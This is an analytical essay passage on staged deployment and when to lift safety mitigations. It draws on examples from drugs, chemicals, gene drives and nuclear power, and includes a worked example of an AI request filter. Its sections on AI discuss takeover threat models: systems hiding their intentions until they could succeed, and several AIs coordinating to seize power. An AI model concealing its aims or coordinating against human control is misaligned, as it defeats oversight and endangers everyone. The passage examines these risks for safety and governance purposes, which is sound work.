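Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* that the harm from small-scale nuclear power is limited. A meltdown can devastate the region around a plant, but the damage is far from global and engineers have studied it at length, so governments can weigh risks against benefits in the usual way. Research that makes the H5N1 bird flu virus more contagious has no such limit, because the number of infections from an escaped virus would not depend on the size of the experiment. The research may help people prepare for a natural pandemic, but Marchant and Stevens (2017), in *Resilience*, think it should proceed only under the strictest safeguards, if at all.

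A company can switch off an online service in minutes, but recalling a physical product also takes legal power. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) originally had strong authority to keep a dangerous drug off the market but little authority to remove one, and usually had to name the product in public and hope that the manufacturer would withdraw it. Lawmakers have since given the FDA more power. The US Department of Agriculture had even less authority when Marchant and Stevens wrote, because it lost all control over a genetically modified crop after approving it for sale. They suspect that this made the department too cautious about granting approval, which is plausible, since an agency that can't withdraw its approvals has good reason to grant fewer of them.

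Engineers can try to build a recall mechanism into the technology itself. Biologists have designed bacteria with "suicide genes" that should kill them if they leave a contained site, but Marchant and Stevens report that nobody had shown these to work in real environments. A recall mechanism can also break along with the technology it controls. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, gives the example of the Viking 1 lander on Mars. In 1982, engineers sent it new software to protect its battery. The update overwrote the program that pointed the antenna, so the lander could never receive a correction.

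Switching away from a deployed technology is sometimes possible but too expensive. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans (2024) describes how heavy-water nuclear reactors were initially cheaper to run than light-water ones and probably safer. The light-water design won because engineers chose it for submarines, and private companies then built on that work. By the time of the Three Mile Island accident, the alternatives had fallen far behind.

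### Organisms that spread and weights that leak

A *gene drive* is an engineered stretch of DNA that almost all of an animal's offspring inherit, so it can spread through a wild population from a small release. Some people have proposed using one to wipe out the mosquito *Aedes aegypti*, which carries the Zika virus. Staged deployment assumes that the developer controls exposure, but here exposure depends on how the mosquitoes breed, so a trial that releases a hundred of them could affect the whole species. One proposed remedy is a "reverse drive", a second release that would undo the first, but it would also spread by itself and would have no record in the wild.

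Researchers can still learn a good deal about gene drives while the organisms are caged. Marchant and Stevens quote a group of gene-drive scientists who disagreed about how much precaution they needed but unanimously recommended combining several strict forms of confinement, because any single one could fail. Eventually, though, someone has to release the organisms, which is a far larger step than all the earlier ones combined.

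Publishing an AI model's weights similarly cannot be undone. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* advises developers to consider, before sharing weights, how a malicious party could modify them, including by training the model further. A clean record on the developer's own servers is weak evidence that publication is safe, because the developer's filters, monitoring and account bans no longer apply once the weights are public. A contained test in which researchers remove the safeguards and train the model to do harm provides better evidence, but it can go out of date because people may find ways to make the model more capable after its release. The blogger thezvi concludes in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that developers who keep control of a model can responsibly move much faster than those who publish it.

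### Harm that appears late

Software companies often release early versions that they know contain bugs and ask users to report them. This works because users notice a crash immediately. Suppose instead that a chemical makes 1% of the people exposed to it ill, but only after 20 years. A thousand people are exposed in the first year, and the number of people newly exposed each year doubles every five years. By the end of year 20, when the first ten cases appear, about 101,000 people have been exposed, and about 1,000 more of them will fall ill even if regulators ban the chemical that day.

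If regulators had limited new exposure to 1,000 people a year, there would be 200 cases in total. If they had allowed a single group of 1,000 and then waited, there would be ten, but everyone else would have gone without the chemical for 20 years. Staged deployment works badly because slow stages lose nearly as much of the chemical's benefit as a ban would, and fast stages expose more people before the results from earlier groups are known. Staging can work only if researchers find an early sign of the disease that appears within a year or two.

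Real chemicals have done much worse. Marchant and Stevens write that hundreds of thousands of workers developed mesothelioma, a cancer, from asbestos. Gans recalls that the chemist Thomas Midgley developed both leaded petrol and freon, a refrigerant whose spread released chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and enlarged the ozone hole over the South Pole. Monitoring refrigerator owners would not have revealed the damage to the ozone layer, because it happened in the upper atmosphere. CFCs therefore fail the condition about early warning, but they partly meet the one about undoing the release, because governments were still able to force a switch to costlier substitutes.

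### Safer tests, and someone to stop

Most new chemicals can be studied in safer ways than by selling them. Toxicologists can test a chemical on cells and animals, and can often predict its toxicity from its structure. A company that skipped these methods and watched its customers instead would be exposing them to risk needlessly. Nanomaterials come closer to meeting the condition, because their toxicity also depends on features such as particle size and surface area, and models that predict toxicity from structure fail for most of them. But other methods may still work, and developers should look for one before they expose the public.

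OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example of a developer pausing a deployment. Limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that the company's tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access, rebuilt its safeguards and then restored access. Pausing was easier because the users were OpenAI's own staff and the company lost no customers. The same decision would be much harder with millions of paying users and a close competitor.

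Some organisations are unwilling to prepare for a failure. Japan's nuclear industry apparently did not stock robots that could work in high radiation because it worried that owning them would make the public think an accident was possible. It lacked them at Fukushima. Others are willing to prepare but act slowly. Many major US regulations take six to eight years to complete, and if a technology's use doubles every year, it grows 64-fold in six years. Marchant and Stevens therefore want agencies to have emergency powers to use as soon as a problem appears.

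### Where ruin is possible

Taleb and colleagues call an outcome *ruin* if a system cannot recover from it, as when a gambler loses everything or a species dies out. They think this kind of harm overrides every other consideration, and they argue that people must not proceed by trial and error where global ruin is possible.

Small chances of ruin add up. If each use of a technology carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin, the overall chance is 63% after 10,000 uses and 95% after 30,000. Each use may look reasonable by itself, and whatever justifies the first also justifies the next. Evidence also arrives too late, because ruin leaves nobody to apply the lesson. A calm record beforehand proves little, as investors found in 2008 after two decades of stable economic data. Taleb and colleagues add that ruin does infinite harm because it lasts forever, so no finite benefit can outweigh even a small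 probability of it. Distrust of scientific models of the danger is a reason for more caution, because greater uncertainty makes extreme outcomes more likely.

Taleb and colleagues object only to some risks. They credit progress to small-scale tinkering, in which mistakes stay local and teach people something. They also recommend barriers that stop damage from spreading, so that people can experiment freely behind them, which is close to deployment under mitigations. They exempt vaccines and small amounts of nuclear power from their rule, but apply it to genetically modified crops because these cross with wild plants and nobody can separate the two afterwards.

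Repeated use leads to certain ruin only if the danger is real and does not shrink fast enough. Suppose people learn to make each use half as risky as the last, starting from 1 in 10,000. The total risk then never exceeds 1 in 5,000, however long they continue. Or suppose the technology has a 10% chance of being dangerous and a 90% chance of being harmless. Endless use then leads to ruin with a probability of 10%, because a harmless technology stays harmless however often people use it. That risk is still appalling, and people cannot learn to reduce it if the first sign of danger is ruin itself. But the objection in this case is that a single gamble is too large, rather than that small risks accumulate.

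The argument from infinite harm also applies to refusing a technology, since the technology might have helped people survive some other catastrophe. If both choices carry any chance of ruin, both have infinite expected harm, so the rule gives no basis for choosing between them and people have to compare probabilities after all. Marchant and Stevens make a similar point about harms short of ruin, that advocates of precaution usually overlook the lives and health lost by going without a technology. Taleb and colleagues reply that promoting genetically modified crops as a cure for famine is like urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty. They would rather turn less corn into fuel, which would free enough food for hundreds of millions of people. Their reply is convincing only where a safer alternative exists.

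Their case against modified crops is also weaker than their general argument. They hold that analysts can tell whether a risk is systemic by studying how things are connected, without knowing what the harm would be. But connections show only how far a harm would travel. A gene that spread through every field and did no harm would not be ruin. Anyone who wants to rule out trials altogether needs to describe a plausible route from spread to destruction. The route is obvious for a more contagious flu virus, but much less obvious for a tomato with a fish gene, one of their examples.

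### No second attempt

Yudkowsky argues that the danger of AI lies in one decisive step, the step to a system intelligent enough to kill everyone if it turned against people.

1. Developers can learn how to make such a system safe only from experiments that people survive.
2. Those experiments use weaker systems, which could not take over and, if they reason correctly, do not expect to succeed.
3. The experiments therefore always differ from the situation that matters, and they differ because they are safe.
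4. If the lessons do not carry over, nobody gets to try again.

Lending someone ten dollars doesn't show whether they can be trusted with a billion. Yudkowsky's engineering example of this problem is Mars Observer, an $813 million probe that NASA lost three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel vapours leaked through a valve and built up during 11 months of weightlessness, which no test on Earth could fully reproduce. The engineers knew the relevant physics and had experience from earlier probes, whereas AI developers understand far less about what happens inside their systems. Yudkowsky does not claim that experience with weaker systems is worthless, or that a takeover would have to be sudden.

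The main reply comes from OpenAI, which used to expect advanced AI to arrive in one sudden jump and at first withheld its GPT-2 model out of concern about malicious uses. It now sees AI development as a series of increasingly useful systems, and infers that developers can make the next one safe by learning from the current one. It concedes that these lessons are "useful but not definitive" for future systems, and says it may restrict a riskier model to trusted users or secure settings.

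Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, defended a similar view in the discussion under *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, his post about a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares had compared testing weak AI to making a colleague called Bob the mock dictator of a town before giving him the country. Barak replied that there will be many Bobs, each with a little more responsibility than the last, from intern to manager to mayor. Disaster would come without warning only if all of them hid their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks. He thinks it much more likely that failures would grow visibly, and that any disaster would follow many missed chances to prevent it.

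His critics answer that small steps do not close the gap. However gradually AI improves, one system will be the first that could succeed in a takeover, and the systems before it have little to gain by trying. Developers will also fix the failures they can see, which may leave the ones they can't. According to thezvi, precautions can stop working abruptly even when progress looks smooth, and iterative deployment is valuable only if developers use it partly to work out when to stop. Fortune (2025) reported a related complaint from Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, that the company's post shifts the burden of proof by favouring release unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. If he is right, OpenAI's position has moved from deployment under mitigations towards release by default.

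In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that drinking from a new bottle of water is also a first critical try, since nobody learns from a fatal poisoning, but it worries no one because poison is so unlikely. People also landed on the Moon at the first attempt, after practising in similar enough conditions. Having no second attempt is therefore frightening only if failure is reasonably likely and safer practice teaches too little.

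Carlsmith would also try to prevent the decisive situation. If power stays spread out and defences keep improving, no single AI system may ever be able to overpower everyone else, and the harm from any one of them would again be limited. He is less hopeful about many systems acting together, because the best defence against one superhuman AI may be mostly other AIs. If those AIs could coordinate, they might succeed where one would fail. Even without coordinating, several could seize power at about the same time, for instance during a war that improved all their chances.

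Marchant and Stevens rely on resilience, as Wildavsky did. Their tools include monitoring, back-up systems, stockpiles of medicine, money set aside for repairs, and off switches. A society that has these can take fewer precautions in advance. In 2017 they chose AI as their leading example because they considered the risk from superintelligence "diffuse and distant". OpenAI says in its post that it expects AI to start transforming the world within a few years, so "distant" no longer seems accurate. Marchant and Stevens also accept that serious and irreversible risks call for restrictions in advance, and that a superintelligent system might resist its off switch. By their own standards, the most powerful AI systems are closer to the modified flu virus than to the products they would release and monitor.

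### Evidence that would decide between them

As a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay observes, much of this disagreement is about how much of what developers learn from one system carries over to the next. Developers could measure this by writing down, before training each new model, how well they expect every safety method to work on it, and then comparing the forecasts with the results. If methods often fail at ordinary steps from one model to the next, Yudkowsky's case becomes much stronger. If the forecasts keep coming true, OpenAI's case improves, but slowly. Twenty successes in a row would show, with 95% confidence, only that the chance of failure per step is below 14%, and only for steps like those twenty.

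If Barak is right, misbehaviour will also remain visible as models improve. A decline in visible misbehaviour would not show whether the danger had gone or was merely hidden, because models are also getting better at recognising tests. Tools for reading a model's internal workings could help to distinguish the two. Barak asked his critics what evidence would change their expectations. One suggested near-zero failure rates on safety tests that a model is capable of passing, or a full human understanding of GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by current standards. Another warned against the first suggestion, because developers who drive a failure rate to zero may mistake that for progress.

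Researchers can also study whether the harm has a limit, by estimating how much damage one system could do against existing defences and how quickly people could stop it. A Lawfare review of the book lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave unsettled: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in a takeover, and what will happen before the first superhuman system. Evidence on the second question is the most relevant to premise 3. Once a system could plausibly overpower human defences, the harm it could do during the learning period has no limit, and developers can no longer justify releasing it in order to learn about it.

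### Society as a laboratory

Most deployments carry smaller risks, but they still expose people who may have had no say. In 1994, Krohn and Weyer described society as a laboratory, because some risks of a new technology cannot be predicted and appear only in real use. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) builds on their idea. It defines a technology as experimental if people have too little experience of using it to judge its benefits and risks. A bridge of a familiar design is not experimental. After more than 50 years of operation, nuclear power is no longer experimental in some respects, but storing nuclear waste still is, because the waste must stay in storage for up to 10,000 years.

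In a paper summarised in *Editors' Overview*, the introduction to a collection on the subject, the philosopher Kroes argues that an experimenter outside the laboratory loses much of the control that a scientist normally has. Calling a deployment an experiment still creates useful obligations. *The Need for Governance by Experimentation*, which concerns biofuels, notes that people can cancel or adjust an experiment, and that participants can withdraw if the results are unacceptable.

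To work out what else the word requires, van de Poel grouped the rules from three codes for research on human subjects under four principles of medical ethics. He then adapted them to technology and arrived at 16 conditions.

| Principle | Van de Poel's conditions, in brief |
|---|---|
| Doing no harm | Use other reasonable ways of learning first; monitor the risks while respecting privacy; be able and willing to adapt or stop; contain risks as far as reasonably possible; scale up deliberately; stay flexible and avoid lock-in; do not undermine resilience |
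| Doing good | Have reason to expect social benefits; settle who is responsible for running, monitoring and stopping the experiment |
| Respect for autonomy | Inform the subjects; obtain approval from democratically legitimate bodies; let subjects influence the experiment; let them withdraw |
| Justice | Leave vulnerable people out, or give them extra protection or benefit; share hazards and benefits fairly; reverse any harm or, if that is impossible, compensate for it |

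The adaptation loosened two of the medical rules. Clinical researchers must show that the expected benefits outweigh the risks, but van de Poel asks only for a reasonable expectation of some benefit, because nobody can yet calculate the balance. Almost any product could meet that standard. The Nuremberg Code, written after the Nazi experiments on prisoners, also requires researchers to avoid death and disabling injury. Van de Poel thinks this is usually impossible for a new technology, and asks instead for containment "as far as reasonably possible".

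A modified flu virus in the best available laboratory would meet that wording, and so would an AI system able to overpower everyone, provided its developers had done their best. An explicit limit on the worst harm would rule out both. Van de Poel intends his list as a framework for debate, and stronger moral reasons can override its conditions, so he could accept such a limit without changing his approach.

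### Patients and bystanders

In a clinical trial, the people who bear most of the risk agree to take part after learning what researchers know about the risks, and they can leave at any time. An independent board approves the study and can stop it if the harm is too great, so the sponsor does not decide alone whether to continue.

A passenger in a driverless taxi has chosen the ride, but a cyclist beside it has not agreed to the risk and can avoid it only by staying off the road. The company that profits from the service also collects most of the data and, unless a regulator steps in, decides whether to continue. AI services can likewise harm people other than the users who accepted the terms, such as the victims of a fraud that a user commits with the system's help.

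Two writers on engineering ethics, Martin and Schinzinger, proposed in the 1980s that engineers should also seek informed consent. Van de Poel objects that often nobody can identify everyone whom a technology might affect, and that asking each of them would give every individual a veto, however large the benefit to the rest. The information people need to consent may also not exist yet, since the experiment is supposed to produce it. People can still knowingly agree to an unknown risk, as the first volunteers for a new drug do to some extent, but they are then agreeing mostly to the terms of the experiment, such as how far it can go and who can end it.

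Van de Poel proposes replacing individual consent with approval by a democratically legitimate body. Because a majority could vote to sacrifice a minority, he adds rights to influence the experiment and withdraw from it, along with the conditions on justice. This can work when the harm would stay within one city or country and the body is free to refuse. It is much weaker for gene drives and published model weights. Mosquitoes and files cross borders, so no parliament can represent everyone exposed, and nobody can withdraw.

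The independent board is the easiest part of clinical practice to copy, because it does not require finding and consulting every bystander. Its members only need to see the data as it comes in and have the power to halt the deployment.

### Liability in place of consent

Where developers cannot ask for permission, the law can at least make them pay for the harm they cause. Because liability applies only after harm has happened, it does not block products that turn out to be safe. It also compensates victims, which a ban does not, and gives developers a financial reason to be careful.

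Gans finds further support for liability in a model of two competing technologies whose harms can be discovered only through use. In the model, making developers liable often leads to better choices than banning a technology or restricting research on it, because developers then take possible harm into account before anyone knows whether it is real. Sometimes the best response to a possible harm is to do more research on the riskier technology, until its benefits outweigh the damage. But Gans assumes that the harm is at most twice the value of one technical advance, so two advances are always enough to offset it. The model therefore supports liability for harms that are already limited, but offers little guidance on harms that are not.

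A company also cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $1 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $10 million. A $50 million safeguard that halved the risk would reduce the expected harm by $500 million but the company's expected loss by only $5 million, so a company that cared only about its own losses would not buy it.

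Victims may also be unable to prove their case. Marchant and Stevens imagine someone whose lungs are damaged by carbon nanotubes. Many companies make or use them, so the victim may not know whom to sue. Courts want studies of human populations, and none existed when Marchant and Stevens wrote. The damage might take decades to appear, and by then the manufacturer may have closed and the deadline for suing may have passed.

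Lawmakers can partly fix this by requiring companies to set money aside in advance. American hazardous-waste sites must carry liability insurance and, when they receive their permits, set aside funds for problems that may emerge decades later. Marchant and Stevens suggest similar bonds or insurance for only the most dangerous new technologies, because such requirements favour older rivals and are hardest on small companies. A bond makes payment more likely, but victims still have to show what caused the harm.

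Liability can reasonably substitute for consent when a driverless car crashes, because investigators can usually establish the cause, the victim can identify the company, and the company can afford the damages. It worked much less well for the asbestos workers, who in Marchant and Stevens's judgment never received adequate compensation for what they and their families lost. Paying for harm afterwards also gives the people exposed no say in whether to take the risk, so even with generous compensation, a deployment still needs public approval and someone independent who can stop it.

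## How to decide that a mitigation can go

A deployment can meet all six conditions and still go wrong when its mitigations are lifted. Under premise 6, people should remove the mitigations that the evidence shows to be unnecessary, and under premise 4, somebody will read the evidence and act on it. But few mitigations are useless. Most prevent a little harm and impose a considerable burden, and the people who know most about both are often the ones who bear the burden.

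A workable rule is to remove or narrow a mitigation when its drawbacks outweigh a cautious upper estimate of the harm it still prevents. The estimate has to be an upper one because a short record is not enough to tell a rare harm from one that never happens. It should leave out harm that other mitigations would prevent anyway, which may be most of it.

### A filter in numbers

Suppose an AI company's filter stops 20,000 requests a month, of which 20 are dangerous and 19,980 are harmless. Engineers propose a narrower filter that would let through 80% of the harmless requests, or 15,984 a month, but also one more of the dangerous ones. If each wrongly blocked request costs its user $1 in lost time, the narrower filter saves users $15,984 a month. It is worth adopting if the expected harm from one dangerous request is less than $15,984.

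A filter against petty fraud would probably pass this test, but a filter against biological weapons might not. If one in a million dangerous requests led to an attack that cost $100 billion, the expected harm per dangerous request would be $100,000, and the company should keep the wider filter.

Removing the filter altogether is a separate decision, and a successful narrowing doesn't justify it. The narrower filter still stops 19 dangerous requests and 3,996 harmless ones. Narrowing allows 15,984 more harmless requests for each dangerous one it lets through, but removing the narrower filter would allow only about 210 more for each. Removal would be worthwhile only if a dangerous request did less than $210 of harm.

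So far we have assumed the company knows that the narrower filter misses one more dangerous request a month. It couldn't learn this by using the filter for a month and comparing the counts. Chance alone moves a monthly count of 20 up or down by 4 or 5 (roughly the square root of 20), so a drop from 20 to 19 is too small to notice. For an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level, the company would need about 240 months with each filter, or 40 years in all.

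Running the narrower filter in shadow operation beside the wider one solves this problem, because the month-to-month variation affects both equally. The log then has 15,985 disagreements a month. At a minute each, reading them all takes about 266 hours, a little less than two people's full-time work. Reading a random tenth would take much less time but would have only a 10% chance of including the dangerous one.

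Suppose the reviewers find one dangerous request in the first month. The calculation behind the rule of three gives an upper limit of 4.7 a month with 95% confidence, so the company should adopt the narrower filter only if each dangerous request does less than about $3,400 of harm. If they find six in six months, the upper limit falls to 2.0 a month and the threshold rises to about $8,100 per request. The threshold rises even though the best estimate is still one a month, because the longer record makes that estimate more certain. Six months of checking also costs users about $96,000 in blocked requests. To justify a change to the weapons filter, the reviewers would have to find no dangerous disagreements for about 19 months.

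These limits assume that the reviewers recognise every dangerous request they read. If they recognise only half, the company should double its estimate. The company can measure how many they recognise by mixing known dangerous requests into the ones they review.

### Designing the change

The company should write down its criterion for lifting the mitigation before it looks at the log. For example, it might decide to adopt the narrower filter if six months of disagreements put the upper limit at no more than two extra dangerous requests a month. Six dangerous requests would meet this criterion but seven would not, and someone who has already seen seven can easily think of a reason not to count one of them.

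The criterion should also state when people will check it. If the company looks every month and makes the change as soon as the results are good enough, an unsafe change gets several chances to pass. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, worked out the size of this effect for trials that compare two equally good treatments. One test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of finding a difference that isn't there. With five looks at the accumulating data the chance rises to 14%, and with ten looks to 19%. (Five separate experiments would give 23%, but each new look reuses most of the old data.)

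The remedy is a stricter test at each look. With five looks, a significance level of 1.58% at each keeps the overall chance of a false positive at 5%, provided the number of looks is fixed in advance. Pocock illustrates this with a lymphoma trial. By the fifth look, tumours had shrunk in 31 of 59 patients on three drugs and in 23 of 67 on two. The difference would have been significant in a single test, at about 4%, but it missed the stricter level, and he judged the result interesting but inconclusive. When he surveyed cancer trials, 22 of the 38 organisers who answered had no stopping rule. Gluud and Thorlund (2025) write in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* that many trials still handle interim analyses loosely, although regulators have endorsed the corrections since 1998.

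Developers should change one mitigation at a time, because removing one can make another matter more. Suppose two independent filters each stop 90% of dangerous requests. With both in place, one dangerous request in 100 gets through. With only one, ten get through, so each filter seems to prevent only nine. A company that tested removing each filter separately and then removed both would expect 18 more dangerous requests in every 100 to get through, but the actual increase would be 99.

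A partial change should come before a full one. If the company gives the narrower filter to a tenth of its users, it expects only one extra dangerous request in ten months, far too few to measure the rate. But if people have found a way to exploit the gap, and a full change would let through 100 extra dangerous requests a month, the partial change will let through about ten in the first month, and the company can stop there. A small trial mainly protects against large surprises, including changes in users' behaviour that shadow operation can't show.

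The company should remove barriers before sensors. If it stops filtering requests but keeps logging them, it can see what the filter was preventing. If it switches off the log too, it will record no dangerous requests, whatever people send. Sensors also have drawbacks, especially when they record private conversations, but removing them should be a later decision with its own criterion.

The plan also needs a trigger for restoring the mitigation. The company could keep the wider filter running in shadow and restore it if reviewers find five or more dangerous disagreements in a month. If the true rate is still one a month, this would cause a false alarm about once in 23 years. If the rate has risen to ten a month, the trigger has a 97% chance of going off in the first month. A rise to three a month would take about five months to set it off, so the company might add a second trigger based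 on a longer period. A trigger is useful only if somebody has the authority to act on it, the wider filter still works, and customers have not built products that depend on the filter's absence.

Lifting a mitigation should usually take stronger evidence than restoring it. Suppose that keeping an unnecessary mitigation for another month does 1 unit of harm, and removing a necessary one does 50 before anyone can restore it. Removal is better only if the probability that the mitigation is necessary is below about 2%. The company therefore needs about 98% confidence that the mitigation is unnecessary to lift it, but a probability just over 2% that it is necessary is enough to restore it. A small gap between the two thresholds would keep the company from lifting and restoring the mitigation every month. The company also need not correct for repeated looks at the data when it watches for trouble,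 since extra false alarms do little harm. Lifting a mitigation can take less evidence than restoring it when the mitigation itself does serious harm, as when a rule keeps a promising drug from dying patients.

### Writing the reasons down

Somebody has to explain why meeting a criterion makes the change safe. Engineers in several industries do this in a *safety case*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a reasoned case, backed by evidence, that the risk of using a system in particular circumstances is acceptable. The developer writes the case, somebody else reviews it, and the decision-makers then read both the case and the review. They presume that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. A safety case has four components, shown here for the narrower filter.

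| Component | In a safety case for the narrower filter |
|---|---|
| Scope | This model and its current users, with logging and the trigger in place; a new model needs a new case |
| Objective | No more than two extra dangerous requests a month, with 95% confidence |
| Argument | Both filters received the same requests; reviewers read every disagreement; attackers will not exploit the gap before the trigger goes off |
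| Evidence | Six months of logs; the share of planted dangerous requests that reviewers recognised; outside testers' attempts to get past the filter |

Setting out the argument this way lets a critic attack one step at a time. The weakest step here is the claim about attackers, because six months of logs from a filter nobody knew about barely support it.

A safety case can also show that an objective is too strict for any operating record to confirm. In an illustrative sketch, Buhl and colleagues set the acceptable risk of an event that kills at least 1,000 people at below one in 10 million a year. By the rule of three, confirming this from an operating record would take about 30 million years without such an event. The sketch relies instead on tests showing that the system lacks the ability to cause such an event.

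Safety cases began in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, according to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). Regulators set goals that operators had to show they had met, instead of prescribing designs in detail. Safety cases later spread to offshore oil, railways and, after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017, high-rise housing. But Habli and colleagues acknowledge that there is little robust evidence that safety cases work. The review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006 also highlighted the danger that safety cases become a bureaucratic exercise.

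In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) see the same danger, which engineers call "paper safety", in recent safety cases for AI. Most of these argue that a finished model is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong with it. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and that the tests before release are only one part of the argument. They think a safety case should start with the design and continue until the system goes out of service. They also discuss Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who would rather developers concentrate on collecting evidence, because he thinks arguing for a conclusion distorts people's judgment.

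Both criticisms apply to lifting decisions. People who write a document to justify a change will tend to conclude that the change is justified, so the reviewer should have to write the best case against it. And an argument about a filter goes out of date as users and models change. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) warns that safety cases are still hard to update continuously at scale, because operating data arrives faster than people can check it and few tools exist for revising the argument when a system's behaviour changes. Until such tools exist, giving every safety case an expiry date is safer.

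### Consent by steps, with an end date

European law has applied this kind of reasoning to genetically modified organisms for 25 years. The European Union's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001) introduced a "step by step" principle, under which developers reduce containment and increase the scale of release gradually, and take each step only if an evaluation of the earlier ones indicates that they can. As adopted in 2001, it includes most of the design choices above:

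- Nobody may begin a release without written consent from the national authority.
- After a release, the developer must report the results for health and the environment to the authority.
- If new information about the risk appears, the developer must act on it immediately, and the authority can change, suspend or end the release.
- Once there is enough experience with a type of organism in a type of ecosystem, regulators can agree on a lighter procedure for it, though still with written consent.
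- Consent to sell a product lasts at most ten years, and regulators can revise every condition when they renew it.

The principle does not specify how much evidence an evaluation needs, so regulators have to decide this case by case. It also cannot prevent containment from limiting what regulators learn. A plant in a sealed greenhouse can't pollinate a neighbour's field, so a greenhouse trial that finds no harm provides little evidence about cross-pollination. The directive partly addresses this by requiring field tests in the ecosystems that a product could affect before anyone sells it. Some steps therefore still expose the environment to a hazard that no earlier step could have revealed.

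The ten-year limit determines what happens if nobody acts. When a permission expires, the restriction returns unless the developer produces evidence for renewing the permission. Under a sunset clause, the restriction itself expires, and the regulator has to produce evidence to keep it. A sunset clause suits a mitigation imposed on a weak suspicion, because it forces a review of a restriction that might otherwise stay forever. It is a poor choice when the harm is severe and the developer holds the data, since the developer could wait for the restriction to expire. Unlike the adaptive speed limits described earlier, which change only with the evidence, an expiry date arrives regardless of the evidence, so it works best as a deadline for making a decision rather than a replacement for one.

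### Early access in exchange for data

American drug regulation offers the longest record of what happens when regulators relax a requirement in exchange for a promise of later data. In 1992, the FDA began to grant *accelerated approval* to some drugs for serious illnesses. A company can sell such a drug after showing that it has an effect, such as shrinking tumours, that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. In return, the company must run a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients actually benefit.

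The data often came late. *Timing of Confirmatory Trials for Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval* (Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome, 2023) looked at approvals from 2012 to mid-2021. Of the 100 required trials that were completed or due, 54 were late. *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), counted only trials that were still incomplete. It found that 104 of the 278 applications approved from 1992 to 2021 had incomplete trials. Of those 104, 35 had passed their original deadline, four of them by between five and nearly twelve years.

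Deadlines can also move. *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021* reports that 22 of 30 long-pending approvals were on schedule, but 12 of those 22 were on schedule only because their milestones had been revised. The other ten were keeping to the original plan. A lifting criterion offers much less protection than it appears to if the parties can renegotiate it after missing it.

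A substantial minority of drugs lost their approval once the results arrived. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) followed 166 approved uses of cancer drugs. By August 2024, 102 had gained full approval, 30 had been withdrawn and 34 were still waiting. Withdrawal took a median of 3.8 years. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* (Du, Zhang and Yang, 2026) covers 161 approvals based on trials without a comparison group. By August 2025, 71 had gained full approval, 23 had been withdrawn and 67 remained unverified.

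Regulators did not always act on bad results. *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications* reports that nine of 86 confirmatory trials for drugs outside cancer failed to verify that the drug worked. Of the eight uses these nine trials covered, three later won full approval through other trials, and only one lost its approval because of a failed trial, more than 11 years after receiving it. Premise 4 can therefore fail even after somebody has collected and read the data.

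*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the early access gave about 179,000 patients in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, some 76,000 extra years of life in total. But three approvals accounted for 68% of that gain. Only 45% of the patients received a drug for a use that proved to lengthen life, and 17% received one for a use that later lost its approval. The extra cost to Medicare averaged about $263,000 per year of life gained. Much stricter rules for early access might have excluded one of the three most successful drugs, and nobody could have been sure beforehand which drugs those would be. These figures support keeping early access in some form and withdrawing the drugs that don't work faster.

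Starting the confirmatory trial before the initial approval seems to bring full approval sooner. In the study by Tibau and colleagues, cancer drugs whose confirmatory trial was already running took a median of 2.8 years to reach full approval, compared with 5.6 years for the rest. Some of that gap may reflect better drugs or better-organised companies. But trials that start after approval are also likely to be slower, because a company already selling the drug gains little by hurrying, and patients who can get the drug from their doctor have less reason to join a trial that might give them something else.

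In December 2022, Congress let the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before accelerated approval, and made companies report on progress every six months. Gibson Dunn's *FDA to Require Confirmatory Trials Be Underway Prior to Accelerated Approval* (2025) describes draft guidance in which the agency says it generally intends to use this power. As of May 2026, the FDA had not issued final guidance on the programme, according to Clinical Leader (2026). Similarly, anyone who wants another kind of mitigation lifted early should already have the study running that could reverse the decision.

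### How a criterion decays

Written criteria fail if the people who apply them can reinterpret them. On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people on board. The cause was hot gas that leaked past the rubber seals, called O-rings, in a joint of one of its booster rockets. In 1977, four years before the first shuttle flew, two NASA engineers had urged a redesign of the joint. Seals recovered from later flights were partly eroded by the gas, but NASA kept flying.

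The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident. His appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, describes how officials cited the damage as evidence of safety. On an earlier flight, gas had eroded a seal to a depth of one third of its radius. In an experiment, a seal had failed only when cut a full radius deep. Officials concluded that they had "a safety factor of three".

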